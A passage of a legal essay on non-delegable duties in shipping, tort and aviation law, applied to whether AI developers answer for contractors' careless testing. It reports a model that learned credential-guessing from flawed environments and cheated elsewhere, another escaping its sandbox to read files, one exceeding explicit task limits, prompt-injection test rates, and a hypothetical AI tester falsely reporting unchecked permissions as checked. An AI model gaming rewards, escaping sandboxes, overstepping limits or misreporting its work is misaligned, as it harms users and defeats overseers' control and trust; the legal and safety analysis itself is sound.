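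Salvage cost about $9.5 million. The owners claimed about $13 million from the cargo owners under general average, an old maritime rule by which everyone with property on a voyage shares the cost of saving it from danger. About 8% of the cargo owners refused to pay, and the case concerned the roughly $800,000 claimed from them. A shipowner cannot collect general average if its own breach of contract caused the loss, so the dispute depended on whether the ship had been seaworthy.

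Teare J, the trial judge, held that it had not. He applied the usual test and found it "inconceivable" that a prudent owner who knew about the defective plan would have let the ship sail. He also found that the master would most probably have stayed in the fairway if the warning had been on the chart. *End of sea passage for "CMA CGM LIBRA"* (Olsen, 2021) reports that the master admitted he would not have chosen his route if he had known about the shallow water.

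The owners had a competent master, who had everything he needed to prepare a proper plan. The cargo owners' expert did not criticise the company's safety management system or its audits. The owners argued that due diligence required only competent officers, proper instructions and regular checks that the officers followed them. They said it would be unfair to make an owner second-guess the master every time a ship was about to leave port.

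The House of Lords had rejected a similar argument about repairers in *The Muncaster Castle*, and Lord Hamblen, writing for a unanimous UK Supreme Court, rejected this one about officers. The Hague Rules require care both in providing a proper crew and in making the ship seaworthy, so a carrier that has taken care over the crew may still have failed to take care over seaworthiness. Having good systems is also only part of the duty. The carrier is responsible for careless passage planning even though it takes specialist skill, just as it is for careless ship repair.

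### Before and after sailing

The owners also relied on the exception for negligent navigation in the Hague Rules, since drawing up a passage plan is part of navigation. Lord Hamblen accepted that the officers' mistake was navigational. But *Maxine Footwear* had settled that the exception does not protect a carrier whose breach of the seaworthiness duty caused the loss, and the ship was already unseaworthy when it left the berth.

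The result therefore depends heavily on when the mistake occurs. The carrier could not rely on the exception because the officers made their mistake while preparing for the voyage. If they had marked the warning on the chart and the master had then carelessly strayed into shallow water, the carrier could normally have relied on it.

Some mistakes at sea still count against the carrier because they stem from a problem that existed at departure. The exception for crew mistakes does not protect the carrier if the crew made the mistake because the carrier had no proper system for carrying out passage plans or had not taken care to provide competent officers. For example, in *The Happy Aras*, which the Admiralty Court decided in January 2026, a ship ran aground on a voyage from Ukraine to Turkey, and cargo insurers refused to pay general average. Girvin (2026), in *Unity Ship Group SA v Euroins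 Insurance JSC (The Happy Aras)*, explains that the master's repeated and serious navigational failures amounted to incompetence. An incompetent master makes a ship unseaworthy from the start. The law firm Hill Dickinson, in *HAPPY ARAS* (2026), reports that the owners failed to prove due diligence.

A defect at departure does not always make a ship unseaworthy. If a porthole is open but the crew can easily reach it, the owner can reasonably expect them to close it before bad weather, but if cargo blocks the way to it, the ship is unfit to sail. The cargo owner also has to prove that the defect caused the loss. Lord Hamblen expected that in many cases the real cause would be bad navigation during the voyage, so most of the cost of such accidents would stay with cargo owners and their insurers.

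One justification for treating the same officer's carelessness differently before and after sailing is that a carrier can supervise preparations in port but has little control over a ship at sea. Carey quotes Sellers LJ, who in 1965 described navigation as very much in the hands of the master and crew. This justification is weaker when the person navigating works in an office on land.

### Ships steered by software

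A maritime autonomous surface ship can operate to some degree without human intervention. People may steer or monitor it from a remote operations centre on land, or its own software may make the decisions. Few such ships carry cargo commercially. The best known, the Norwegian *Yara Birkeland*, has operated since 2022. According to Carey, it still has a crew on board while it uses autonomous systems in preparation for sailing without one.

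Carey argues that the carrier's duty should cover the remote operations centre as well as the ship. The carrier would have to take care that the centre had competent operators, protection against cyberattacks and backup systems. If it hired an outside company to run the centre, it would be responsible for that company's failures, as it is for a repair yard's.

The carrier might recover little of the money. Carey examines a standard contract for managing autonomous ships from BIMCO, a shipping industry association. The contract generally limits the manager's liability for each incident to ten times the manager's annual fee. It also excludes most liability for mistakes by the crew, a term that includes remote operators.

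It is less clear whether a carrier is responsible for the work of the company that wrote its software. In a 2023 lecture to the Association of Average Adjusters, Sir Nigel Teare, who had tried *The CMA CGM Libra*, imagined a computer producing a defective passage plan because of a fault in software the owner had bought. Splash247's *AI and automated ships pose new challenges in casualty liability* reports that another judge, Sir Richard Aikens, had suggested the owner would not be in breach, because the defect arose before the ship came into the owner's orbit. Teare thought this appeared correct.

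The owner would still have to monitor the software with care and skill after acquiring it. But Teare suspected that negligent monitoring would be hard to prove, according to The Maritime Executive's *Will Owners of Autonomous Ships be Liable for Autonomous Mistakes* (2023). Stevens, in *Carrier liability for unmanned ships*, similarly argues that the carrier's due diligence consists of choosing systems, assessing their reliability and protecting them against hacking.

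On Teare's view, a cargo owner could lose protection when software replaces an officer. The carrier is liable if the second officer leaves a warning out of the passage plan, but may escape liability if purchased software leaves out the same warning, even though the danger to the cargo is the same. *Angliss* supports this result for a program that the supplier finished before the carrier acquired it. It gives less support when the supplier updates the program later or adapts it to a particular ship, because the supplier is then working on something the carrier already has. A careless update the day before sailing looks more like the fitter leaving nuts loose than a flaw in the original hull.

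*Seaworthiness and Autonomous Ships* (So and Sooksripaisarnkit, 2021) quotes Sir Bernard Eder, a former judge, who thought a software maker's fault raised questions "not necessarily very different" from those about conventional ships. It also quotes the shipping lawyer Simon Baughen, who expected that a voyage programmer's carelessness would make the ship unseaworthy. That conclusion follows naturally from *The CMA CGM Libra* if the programmer prepares a particular voyage for the carrier.

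Teare distinguished a defect in the software from a bad decision by artificial intelligence during the voyage. He suggested that a court might treat the bad decision as negligent navigation, as if the officer on watch had made it, so the carrier could use the navigation exception. Carey doubts this, because the exception covers the master, mariners, pilots and the carrier's servants, and software without legal personality is none of these. She thinks a failure of the system may instead indicate unseaworthiness, or possibly a latent defect.

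Carey has the better argument on the wording. The distinction may also be hard to apply. An AI system that misjudges a shoal might be working exactly as it was when the ship left port, and its error would then be evidence of a weakness that existed before departure. So and Sooksripaisarnkit add that nobody may be able to explain why a machine-learning system made a particular decision. They propose that the law require transparent and explainable algorithms on fully autonomous ships, so that judges can assess whether the software was fit for the voyage.

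Carey cites the view that it would be unreasonable to expect a carrier to understand every line of code in a complex system, and that running diagnostic tests and keeping the software secure and up to date should be enough. She makes this point mainly about cargo-handling software. She is more doubtful that carriers could use the latent-defect exception for faults that make the ship itself unseaworthy.

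### The IMO's code for autonomous ships

The IMO adopted its first safety code for autonomous ships in May 2026. The code, in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026), applies to cargo ships and their remote operations centres, and is meant to make these ships as safe as conventional ones. It provides for surveys and certificates for both ship and centre, and has chapters on risk assessment, system design (including testing) and software. It also uses an "operational envelope", which describes a ship's capabilities and limits. A ship that can no longer stay within its envelope must enter a "fallback state" defined in advance.

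The code took effect on 1 July 2026, but it is not mandatory. The IMO plans to adopt a binding version by July 2030, which would come into force on 1 January 2032 (*New international framework will regulate ships*, 2026). Under the current code, the master keeps overall responsibility for the ship at all times, even when on land. In *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (2026), which is based on a draft of the code, Friedman questions whether any function can be truly autonomous if the code also requires human oversight.

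The code does not change the Hague Rules or settle whether a carrier is responsible for its software supplier's work. Its technical definition of "agent" includes software that performs or supervises control actions, but that does not make the software the carrier's agent in law. The code is more likely to influence the standard of care. Shortly before its adoption, Carey expected courts to judge remote operations centres against it, much as Teare J had used the IMO's guidelines on passage planning.

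The master's continuing responsibility may also narrow the gap that Teare identified. The existing guidelines say that the master should approve the passage plan before departure. If a computer leaves out a warning and the master carelessly approves the plan, the carrier is liable for the master's mistake even if it does not answer for the programmer's. The cargo owner remains unprotected if a careful master, and everyone else working for the carrier, would have missed the fault.

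## Where else does the law refuse to let a duty be delegated?

A carrier owes its duty to cargo owners, who have a contract with it or hold its bill of lading. Many of the people AI agents harm will have no such link to the developer, so supporters of a fitness duty that protects them need examples of non-delegable duties owed to strangers. English law has few, but American law has many more. American courts once extended a shipowner's duty so far that Congress intervened.

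### The five features in *Woodland*

In *Woodland*, the swimming-lesson case, the UK Supreme Court considered when English law makes a duty non-delegable. Lord Sumption set aside the cases about hazards and found five features that the rest share. The table applies these features to the pupil and to the earlier example of a stranger who loses his records because a testing firm skipped part of a test.

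| Feature | The pupil | The stranger |
|---|---|---|
| The claimant is especially vulnerable or depends on the defendant for protection | Yes | Arguable, since he cannot inspect the agent |
| An earlier relationship places the claimant in the defendant's custody, charge or care, and the defendant takes on a positive duty to protect her | Yes | No, he has had no dealings with the developer |
| The claimant has no control over how the defendant performs the duty | Yes | Yes |
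| The defendant delegates an integral part of the duty, and the contractor takes over its care of the claimant | Yes | No, the firm takes over the testing but has nobody in its care |
| The contractor is careless in the delegated task itself | Yes, on the facts alleged | Yes |

A stranger is not in the defendant's custody or care, and those requirements keep the English duty narrow. Almost any accident victim can say that he had no influence over the defendant's arrangements. Lord Sumption considered the essential element to be the defendant's control over the claimant, for the purpose of a task the defendant had taken on.

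He approved earlier decisions that show how strict this is. In *Myton v Woods* (1980), an education authority hired a taxi firm to drive children to and from school. The authority was not liable for the firm's negligence, because its duty was only to arrange and pay for the transport. A developer could similarly argue that it only had to arrange an evaluation. That argument fails under the wording of the fitness duty, which requires the developer to see that the work itself meets the standard of care. But the wording does not create the missing relationship between the developer and the victim.

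A developer's customers come closer to being owed a non-delegable duty. Lord Sumption mentioned that someone who is paid to look after another person's goods must see that whoever keeps them takes proper care. A developer that runs an agent on its own servers and stores a customer's files is in a similar position, though it is doubtful whether files count as goods. Unlike the stranger, customers also usually have a contract that deals with the loss.

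Lord Sumption's reasons for the duty apply to the stranger more readily than the five features do. He said that parents generally know nothing about a school's contractors and cannot influence the choice, so only the school can check whether the contractors are competent. He added that until fairly recently schools had used their own staff for most of the work they now contract out. Both points could apply to a developer that moves its testing to an outside firm. But he insisted that a non-delegable duty must differ from an ordinary one by more than degree, and that the level of risk cannot determine whether a duty is non-delegable. An English claimant would therefore not win just by proving that AI agents are dangerous.

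### Hazards to outsiders

The cases that Lord Sumption put aside do protect strangers. In the nineteenth century, English courts held clients liable when their contractors created dangers in public places, and a court in 1934 extended the principle to "extra-hazardous" work in general. Lord Sumption thought many of these decisions drew arbitrary lines between ordinary and extraordinary hazards and courts might need to reconsider them. He said their justification, if they have one, is probably a special policy for work that exposes the public to exceptional danger. An agent that clears out old files would be hard to fit into that category.

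The High Court of Australia has offered a broader reason, based on control over the source of the danger rather than over the claimant. In *Burnie Port Authority v General Jones* (1994), fire spread from the defendant's premises and damaged the claimant's stored goods. The court held that someone who controls premises and allows a dangerous activity there owes a non-delegable duty to people outside. It considered those people especially vulnerable because they have no control over what happens on the premises.

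*Burnie* is probably the best precedent in the *Woodland* judgment for a stranger harmed by an AI agent. The stranger cannot inspect the developer's testing, just as a neighbour cannot inspect the inside of a warehouse. But a court would have to extend a rule about land to software that runs on other people's computers, and it would still have to find the activity dangerous. *Burnie* also merged two areas of tort law, which English courts have declined to do.

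### The careless mechanic in *Maloney v Rath*

American judges often rely on the Restatement of Torts, a summary of the case law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics. Its second edition keeps the general rule about independent contractors but lists many exceptions. The main ones cover:

- work that creates an unreasonable risk of bodily harm unless someone takes special precautions (section 416)
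- a landowner's duty to keep property reasonably safe (section 422)
- the upkeep of equipment for activities that threaten serious injury or death if the upkeep is careless (section 423)
- safeguards that a statute or regulation requires for other people's safety (section 424)
- activities that need a franchise from a public authority (section 428)

None of these requires the victim to be in the defendant's care. In *Maloney v. Rath* (1968), the California Supreme Court applied sections 423 and 424 to an ordinary motorist. Ramona Rath's brakes failed because a hydraulic hose had burst, and her car hit Kathleen Maloney's, which was stopped in a left-turn lane. About three months earlier, Rath's mechanic had overhauled the brakes and fitted the hose so badly that it rubbed against a wheel. He had also inspected the car about two weeks before the accident, after another collision. A qualified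 person would have noticed the problem, but Rath was not a mechanic and the brakes gave her no warning.

Chief Justice Traynor accepted that Rath had not been negligent, and he refused Maloney's request to make motorists strictly liable for brake failure. This accident was simple, he said, but another might involve both a brake failure and a broken stoplight, and nobody could say in advance who would be strictly liable to whom. He said only the legislature could work out rules for such cases. But he held that the duty to take care over the brakes was non-delegable, so Rath was liable for the mechanic's carelessness. The only question left for a new trial was how much she owed.

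Traynor reasoned that the owner of a car gets the main benefit from it, chooses the mechanic, can insist on one who could pay a claim, and can demand an indemnity. He also considered the cost of insuring against accidents a proper cost of driving. He added that non-delegable duties reduce the need for strict liability by making victims of negligence more likely to find a defendant who can pay.

In a companion case, *Clark v. Dziabas*, an expert called the soldering on a failed brake line "very amateurish", and nobody knew who had done it or when. The California Supreme Court held that a car owner must prove both that they took care themselves and that no contractor's negligence caused the failure. The owners of the *Fjord Wind* lost because they lacked similar proof about their engine builder.

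If a private motorist is responsible for her mechanic's hidden mistake, it seems odd to excuse a company that employs engineers and chooses specialist testers. But Rath was using the car, so her closest counterpart is the deployer, while the developer looks more like the car's manufacturer. Traynor's reasons still favour making the developer responsible for its testing firm, because the developer chose the firm and could have asked it for an indemnity, and the deployer could do neither. His list of existing non-delegable duties also includes a closer match, a general contractor's duty to build safely. Like a developer, a general contractor uses other firms to make something and then hands it over to someone else.

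The Restatement would not help every victim. Section 423 might cover an agent that controls industrial machinery, but is unlikely to cover one that tidies an office archive. Section 424 applies only where a statute or regulation already requires particular safeguards. If a legislature ordered developers to test access permissions before release, an American court could probably hold a developer liable for a contractor's careless test without further legislation. Without such a law, the stranger who lost his records would be asking the court for a new exception.

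### Dock workers and the shipowner's duty

American courts went further for people injured on ships. By 1944 shipowners were strictly liable to their own crews for injuries caused by an unseaworthy ship. The Hague Rules had weakened the duty owed to cargo owners but not the duty owed to crews. The courts then had to decide whether shipowners also owed this duty to workers employed by someone else.

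Sieracki worked for a stevedoring firm, which loads and unloads ships. In December 1942 he was lowering part of a railway freight car into the hold of the *Robin Sherwood* when a shackle broke because of a flaw from its forging, and the falling gear injured him. The trial court blamed two companies involved in building the ship for not testing the shackle adequately before installing it. The court found that the shipowner had no duty to test it and had not been negligent.

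The US Supreme Court nevertheless upheld the shipowner's liability in *Seas Shipping v Sieracki* (1946). Justice Rutledge reasoned that crews had done the loading until recently, that the work was just as dangerous whoever paid the worker, and that the owner could spread the cost across the shipping industry. He called seaworthiness a duty that the owner "cannot delegate" and would not let the owner escape it by "parcelling out his operations to intermediary employers". Three dissenting justices replied that dock workers were not under a ship's discipline and, unlike sailors, could leave a dangerous ship.

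This duty was strict as well as non-delegable. In 1954 the Court extended it, holding a shipowner liable when loading gear broke, even though the stevedoring firm had supplied the gear, as the Michigan Law Review reported in *Admiralty*.

The US Supreme Court limited the strict duty in 1959, in a case about Walter Halecki, who died after cleaning a pilot boat's generators with a toxic solvent. It held by five votes to four that the duty did not cover him because he was doing specialist work that ships' crews had never done. Justice Brennan objected that the owner escaped the duty because its ship was modern and complicated and contracting out such work had become usual. A fitness duty limited to work that developers traditionally do themselves would have the same weakness, because a young industry has few traditions and developers could contract out the riskiest work first.

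### How the cost came back to the stevedoring firms

A 1927 federal statute had given dock workers a separate remedy. Their employer had to pay them fixed compensation regardless of fault, and in return they could not sue the employer. They could still sue other parties, including the shipowner.

Frank Palazzolo was unloading a ship in Brooklyn in 1949 when a 3,200-pound roll of pulpboard broke loose and injured his leg. His employer, Ryan Stevedoring, had not secured the rolls properly when it loaded them in South Carolina. Ryan's insurer paid about $12,800 for compensation and medical care. Palazzolo then sued the shipowner, and a jury awarded him $75,000.

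In the US Supreme Court's *Ryan Stevedoring Co., Inc. v. Pan-Atlantic Steamship Corp* (1956), the shipowner recovered that sum from Ryan. Their agreement contained no indemnity clause, but the majority held that a promise to load a ship includes a promise to load it safely. Ryan could not use the ship's officers' failure to notice and correct the bad stowage as a defense. In 1964 the Court added that a stevedoring firm could owe an indemnity for defective equipment even if it had not been negligent.

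Under the two lines of cases, a worker who could not sue his employer sued the shipowner, which then recovered the damages from the employer. According to the federal Third Circuit's decision in *Hurst v. Triad Shipping Company* (1977), stevedoring firms' insurance came to cost as much as $40 for every $100 of wages. Insurance rates rose by 300% between 1961 and 1972, while workers' compensation rates stayed the same. Much of each premium went to litigation.

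Congress ended the arrangement with the *Longshoremen's and Harbor Workers' Compensation Act Amendments of 1972*, which substantially increased compensation, abolished dock workers' unseaworthiness claims and barred shipowners from passing the damages on to the worker's employer. Workers could still sue a shipowner for negligence. The House committee's report said that workers should not have any special maritime claim, and it gave "non-delegable duty" as one example.

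In *Scindia Steam Navigation v De los Santos* (1981), the US Supreme Court held that a shipowner may generally rely on the stevedoring firm and need not supervise it once work has begun. The owner must still take care to hand over a reasonably safe ship and warn of hidden dangers. It may also have to step in if it knows that the firm is still using ship's equipment that is obviously dangerous.

After the reform, a shipowner that was partly at fault could still have to pay for more than its share. In the US Supreme Court's *Edmonds v. Compagnie Generale Transatlantique* (1979), a jury attributed 20% of the fault to the shipowner, 70% to the stevedoring firm and 10% to the worker. The shipowner had to pay 90% of the damages and could no longer recover any of it from the firm.

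Opponents of a fitness duty can fairly point out that Congress rejected non-delegable duties by name. But the Third Circuit described the duty Congress had in mind as a kind of liability without fault, whereas a claimant relying on the fitness duty would have to show careless work. Congress also raised dock workers' guaranteed compensation in exchange for the claims it took away, and the stranger has no such scheme. The warning about cost is more relevant, because if every claim against a developer leads to another against its testing firm, both companies will have to insure against the same loss and pay lawyers.

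### Airline maintenance and ValuJet 592

A U.S. Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulation, 14 CFR 121.363, similarly makes an airline primarily responsible for the airworthiness and maintenance of its aircraft. The airline may hire another company to do the maintenance, but it keeps that responsibility.

On 11 May 1996, ValuJet Flight 592 caught fire shortly after leaving Miami and crashed in the Everglades, killing all 110 people on board. SabreTech, a maintenance contractor, had removed chemical oxygen generators from other ValuJet aircraft. These devices become extremely hot when set off, so they need safety caps in transit. SabreTech mechanics signed work cards saying they had fitted the caps, but they had not. The company then sent the boxed generators to ValuJet with paperwork that described the generators as empty, and the boxes went into the hold of Flight 592.

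The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, blamed SabreTech for the way it prepared, packed and labelled the generators. It also blamed ValuJet for failing to oversee its contractor properly, and the FAA for not requiring smoke detectors and fire suppression in that type of hold.

The regulation was already in force, so making an airline responsible for its contractors was not enough to ensure that it supervised them. The crash also doesn't show how the rule applies to a careful airline whose contractor is careless, because the investigators found that ValuJet itself had failed. But the signed cards closely resemble the testing firm's report in the AI example, because in both cases a client receives complete paperwork for safety work that nobody has done.

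The airline rule mainly concerns the airline and its regulator. ValuJet stopped flying for more than three months in 1996 after an FAA investigation, but a bereaved family must bring a separate claim to get damages. A court could use the regulation in deciding that claim, much as Traynor used California's rules on brakes. Similarly, a regulator could make developers of AI agents responsible for testing, and courts could then treat the developers' duty to victims as non-delegable.

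### The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's view

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published its final statement on liability for AI harms in July 2026. It expects contracts to settle most disputes between companies in the AI supply chain, and negligence to be the main basis for other claims. Mishcon de Reya points out that nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system itself, but an employer can be vicariously liable for an employee who misuses one.

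A&O Shearman's *AI liability* explains that, in the Taskforce's example of the hospital trust with a faulty diagnostic tool, a trust that is liable to the patient would have to seek a contribution from the tool's developer. The example meets Lord Sumption's requirements about custody but fits his fifth feature less well, because that feature requires a careless third party and a tool can give a wrong diagnosis without anyone having been careless.

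The Taskforce is more cautious about developers. The maker of a specialised tool for reading medical scans may owe patients a duty of care if it knew, or should have known, that errors were likely, hard for radiologists to spot and harmful. A company whose general-purpose model is used in other firms' products is unlikely to owe a duty for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses.

That does not excuse every company with a general-purpose model. A company that turns its model into an agent and sells it for office administration can easily foresee that the agent might delete the wrong files. The fitness duty covers only the intended use, so it would mostly avoid the problem of unpredictable uses. Pinsent Masons also reports the Taskforce's view that a developer is more likely to be liable the more its system can do without human input.

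The Taskforce suggests that application developers may be more likely to have taken on a duty of care if they have issued software updates to deal with risks. It cites *Tulip Trading* (2023), in which the Court of Appeal thought it arguable that software developers owed duties to cryptocurrency owners because they controlled updates to the code. A&O Shearman notes the risk that developers will avoid helpful updates, but expects the danger of leaving a known fault in place to outweigh it.

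A developer might also be liable for creating a "source of danger" if it releases a system without suitable safeguards and knows that people could misuse it to cause certain kinds of harm. The Taskforce calls this "not impossible" but expects such cases to be rare, especially for general-purpose systems. It compares the developer to a knife manufacturer, which knows some buyers will commit crimes. A&O Shearman doubts the comparison, because misuse of an AI model could do far more serious and widespread damage, but agrees that liability would be rare.

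Strict liability offers little help because the Consumer Protection Act 1987 generally applies to AI only when it forms part of a physical product, such as a car. The Law Commission announced in 2025 that it would review how the Act treats software.

The Taskforce also says that if a defendant has not kept records that would explain what its AI system did, a court may draw inferences against it or view the claimant's evidence more generously. Cargo owners have a stronger form of this protection, because a carrier must prove due diligence from the start.

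The statement is not binding, but English judges have adopted the Taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts, according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified*. A patient could cite the statement against a hospital trust, but it would help much less in persuading a judge that a developer owes a non-delegable duty to a stranger.

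## Whose work would an AI developer have to answer for?

A court that applied the fitness duty would have to decide whose carelessness the developer answers for. Under shipping law, a carrier answers for the carelessness of its repair yard but not of the yard that built the ship. AI developers also rely on outside workers and firms to help prepare agents for release. They use AI systems for this work too, and no shipping case has dealt with a worker that is not a person.

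### Who prepares an agent for release

In September 2026 the American company Anthropic published a long report, *System Card* (2026), on Claude Fable 5.1, a model that can write software and operate a computer as an agent. Claude Mythos 5.1, a version for vetted users, has the same weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine how a model behaves) but looser safeguards. According to the report, the training data came from the public internet, public and private datasets, and text generated by other AI models. Workers hired through outside data platforms compare the models' answers, evaluate their safety and try to provoke bad behaviour.

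Models also learn by practising in training environments, which set tasks and score the results. Some of the environments for computer use accidentally rewarded the model for guessing login credentials. The model then cheated in similar ways in environments it had not trained in. A mistake in one environment can therefore affect how an agent behaves elsewhere. Anthropic audited every computer-use environment and removed the faulty ones from future training.

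Anthropic ran most of its evaluations in-house, but it also used outside results in its risk assessment and its decision to launch. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, assessed whether Mythos 5.1 could automate AI research. It had access to the model for ten business days and relied mainly on background research and on information from Anthropic, including 212 benchmark scores and an interview with an employee. METR said it was not verifying compliance with Anthropic's policies.

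The security company Gray Swan tested the models against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a file or web page to hijack an agent. It also found an error in its tests for earlier system cards. Some runs labelled "without thinking" had let the model reason before acting, because a default setting in Anthropic's software had changed and the testers had not set the option explicitly. Gray Swan corrected the error, which may not have been careless. But if a similar error led to harm, a victim might struggle to prove which company was to blame. Under the fitness duty, the victim would not need to prove this, because the developer would answer for both companies' work.

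Outside testers also find problems that developers miss. One of Anthropic's partners noticed the model exploiting a flaw in its sandbox, a closed test environment, to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low-severity but acknowledged that external evaluators, not its own evaluations, had caught this and other recent cases.

Cloud providers supply computing power and sometimes sell access to the finished model. OpenAI, for example, offers GPT-6 Astra through its own services, Microsoft Azure and AWS Bedrock, as it announced in *GPT-6 Astra*. Government bodies may also test a model. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* reports on tests by the UK AI Security Institute, in which Astra sometimes went beyond its task even though the testers had made the limits explicit.

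AI systems now write much of the code at leading developers and do some of the research. Anthropic's staff used Mythos 5.1 extensively in their own work before its release. Its successor helped engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). AI systems also take part in the safety work. For Mythos 5.1, experts read hundreds of transcripts, and AI models helped review many more. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes Claude's review of the company's risk assessment.

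*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) warns that companies may use their most advanced systems internally for long periods to help build the next ones, with less and less human oversight. If they do, AI systems rather than people will do a growing share of the work that determines an agent's fitness.

### Applying the maritime limits

In the shipping cases, courts ask whether someone was doing the carrier's work and whether the carrier already had the ship. The table shows how these questions apply to AI development. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download.

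| Work | Closest shipping example | Does the developer answer for carelessness in it? | What must the developer do itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work done for this release, such as a custom training environment or permissions test | The repairers in *The Muncaster Castle* | Yes, including carelessness by subcontractors | Define the job properly |
| Stock datasets and benchmarks | Stock parts, though no court has tested the argument | Probably not | Choose and check them carefully |
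| An open-weight model that the developer buys in or adapts | The shipbuilders in *Angliss* | Not for the original training, but yes for the adaptation | Look for faults that reasonable tests would reveal |
| General cloud computing | Stock parts again | Probably not, except for work the provider does specially for the agent | Choose a suitable provider |
| Tools that the deployer connects later | The shipper's container in *The Kapitan Sakharov* | No | Prepare the agent for the tools its intended use makes likely |
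| Tests by a government institute that the developer did not hire | No close example | No | Act on the results |

One company's work can fall into two rows. Gray Swan selected 1,804 attacks for a benchmark that it uses on several companies' models, and that collection looks like a stock product. But when Gray Swan runs the attacks on a new model for the developer's system card, it is working on that release. The mislabelled runs are work of this second kind, similar to an engineer adjusting a standard radar for a particular ship.

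Data suppliers are harder to classify. Ramakrishnan imagines a supplier that carelessly selects the data for fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular purpose. The shipping cases suggest that the developer should answer for that carelessness if the supplier assembled the data specifically for it. If the supplier sells the same dataset to everyone, the developer probably only has to choose and inspect the dataset carefully.

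This gives developers a reason to buy ready-made data and tests even when custom ones would be safer. The duty to inspect limits the problem, because *The Happy Ranger* suggests that a developer would have to test a dataset properly if its faults would not show otherwise. Still, the line between stock and custom work is probably the weakest part of the analogy, because data suppliers can easily present custom work as a standard product.

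Payment is a poor test of who works for the developer. If a charity evaluates an agent for free at the developer's request, and the developer relies on the result instead of running its own test, the charity is doing part of the developer's work. A government institute that chooses its own tests is not doing the developer's work, but a developer that drops a necessary test because it expects the institute to run one has left its own work incomplete.

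The developer also decides what a tester is asked to check. A tester with a narrow brief may do everything it agreed to do with proper care. If the brief left out something important, the developer itself was careless, and ordinary negligence law is enough to hold it responsible without a non-delegable duty.

The developer answers for the agent's readiness to handle the deployer's tools, but not for the tools themselves. Kierans and colleagues describe a comparable rule for nuclear operators, who remain liable for harm that third parties cause if the operators failed to take adequate security measures. A developer might similarly be liable if its office agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in an ordinary email, because the developer should expect such an agent to read email.

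### Is the developer a carrier or a shipbuilder?

The table puts the developer in the carrier's place, but an opponent can object that a developer is more like a shipbuilder. The developer makes an agent and supplies it to others. The deployer then sends it out on particular jobs, as a carrier sends a ship on voyages. The Hague Rules impose their duty on the carrier and none on the shipbuilder. On this view, shipping law supports a fitness duty for deployers but not for developers.

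*Angliss* protected carriers, not careless shipbuilders. Under the decision, cargo owners cannot recover from the carrier when a builder's hidden mistake damages their goods. This limit matters fairly little for most of a ship's life, because ships need regular surveys and repairs, and the carrier answers for that work. An agent's fitness depends far more on what happened before the deployer received it. If the deployer is treated as the carrier and the developer only as the builder, the deployer would not answer for most of the work that determines the agent's fitness.

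That is a policy reason to create a duty, rather than one drawn from the shipping cases. The analogy to those cases depends on what the developer does after release, which differs between a hosted agent and released weights.

#### Hosted agents

A hosted agent runs on computers that the developer owns or rents, and the deployer reaches it over the internet. The developer keeps working on the agent and monitoring it. OpenAI, for example, monitors GPT-6 Astra for misaligned behaviour whenever outside customers use it with tools, and this monitoring uses a significant amount of computing power.

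The developer may even decide which model does the deployer's job. When a request to Fable 5.1 sets off certain safeguards, an older model answers it. In one set of prompt injection tests on coding tasks, Anthropic reports that the older model, Claude Opus 4.8, handled 95% of the requests that received a valid response. Attacks succeeded 9.77% of the time against Opus 4.8 and never in the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. An additional safeguard cut the overall rate to about 2%. The tests were deliberately difficult, but they show that a developer, unlike a shipbuilder whose ship has sailed, still makes choices that can affect safety while the agent is running.

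A developer that hosts an agent is more like a shipowner that charters out a ship with its crew. The charterer decides what to carry and where, while the owner maintains the ship and employs the crew. Similarly, the deployer chooses the tasks, files and permissions, and the developer keeps the agent running. The comparison is still imperfect because cargo owners entrust their goods to the ship, whereas a stranger whose records the agent deletes has not entrusted them to the developer or the deployer.

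Agency law, which covers people who act on behalf of others, offers another way to describe the developer's role. An agent acts for a principal, who in the case of an AI agent appears to be the user. Lee (2025), in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, argues that developers are principals too, though hidden ones. Lee describes their influence as "persistent, extensive, obscured, though incomplete", even while the agent supposedly acts for the user alone. Lee thinks existing agency law cannot deal with this properly and wants to adapt it rather than abandon it.

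A few months earlier, *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI* (Stocker and Lehr, 2025) used the same term for developers, platform providers and advertisers whose aims an agent may serve alongside its user's. For instance, a shopping agent might favour the developer's business partners without the user knowing.

Lee's idea weakens the objection that developers are only builders, because a developer keeps a hidden influence over what its agents do that a shipbuilder does not have over a ship's later voyages. But Lee is mainly concerned with transactions that agents carry out for their users. A developer's influence over those transactions does not by itself show that the developer should pay for a testing firm's mistake. And because that influence is incomplete, the deployer must remain responsible for what it controls, such as whether an agent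 has access to files the agent does not need.

#### Released weights

The objection is much stronger when a developer releases an agent's weights for download. The developer cannot monitor or update the downloaded copies, and whoever downloads them may remove the safeguards. Ramakrishnan argues that such a model no longer acts on the developer's behalf, just as a young person who gets job training from a charity does not act for the charity in a later job.

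He uses this argument against vicarious liability. It does not rule out the fitness duty, which covers work done before release and applies whether or not the agent acts for the developer. He also finds it plausible that someone should have a claim against a developer that uploads a model without taking any care to prevent harmful outputs. The remaining dispute is whether the developer should also answer for a contractor's carelessness.

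Traynor's example of the general contractor fits better than the cases about carriers, which help little here because the developer is in the builder's position. There is also an argument from consistency. Suppose a developer offers the same agent both as a hosted service and as a download, and a testing firm carelessly skips part of the only permissions test. The hosted version destroys one stranger's records, and an unmodified download destroys another's. Because the same omission caused both losses, it would be hard to justify giving only the first stranger a claim.

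If another company adapts the downloaded model and releases its own agent, that company becomes a developer too. It must answer for its changes and test the original model.

### Can an AI system's work be careless?

Suppose an AI system replaces the testing firm in the earlier example. The developer tells it to check 500 access permissions. It checks 460 but reports that all 500 are in order, and one of the 40 it skipped is faulty. The developer had good reason to trust the system and had sampled its reports without finding anything wrong.

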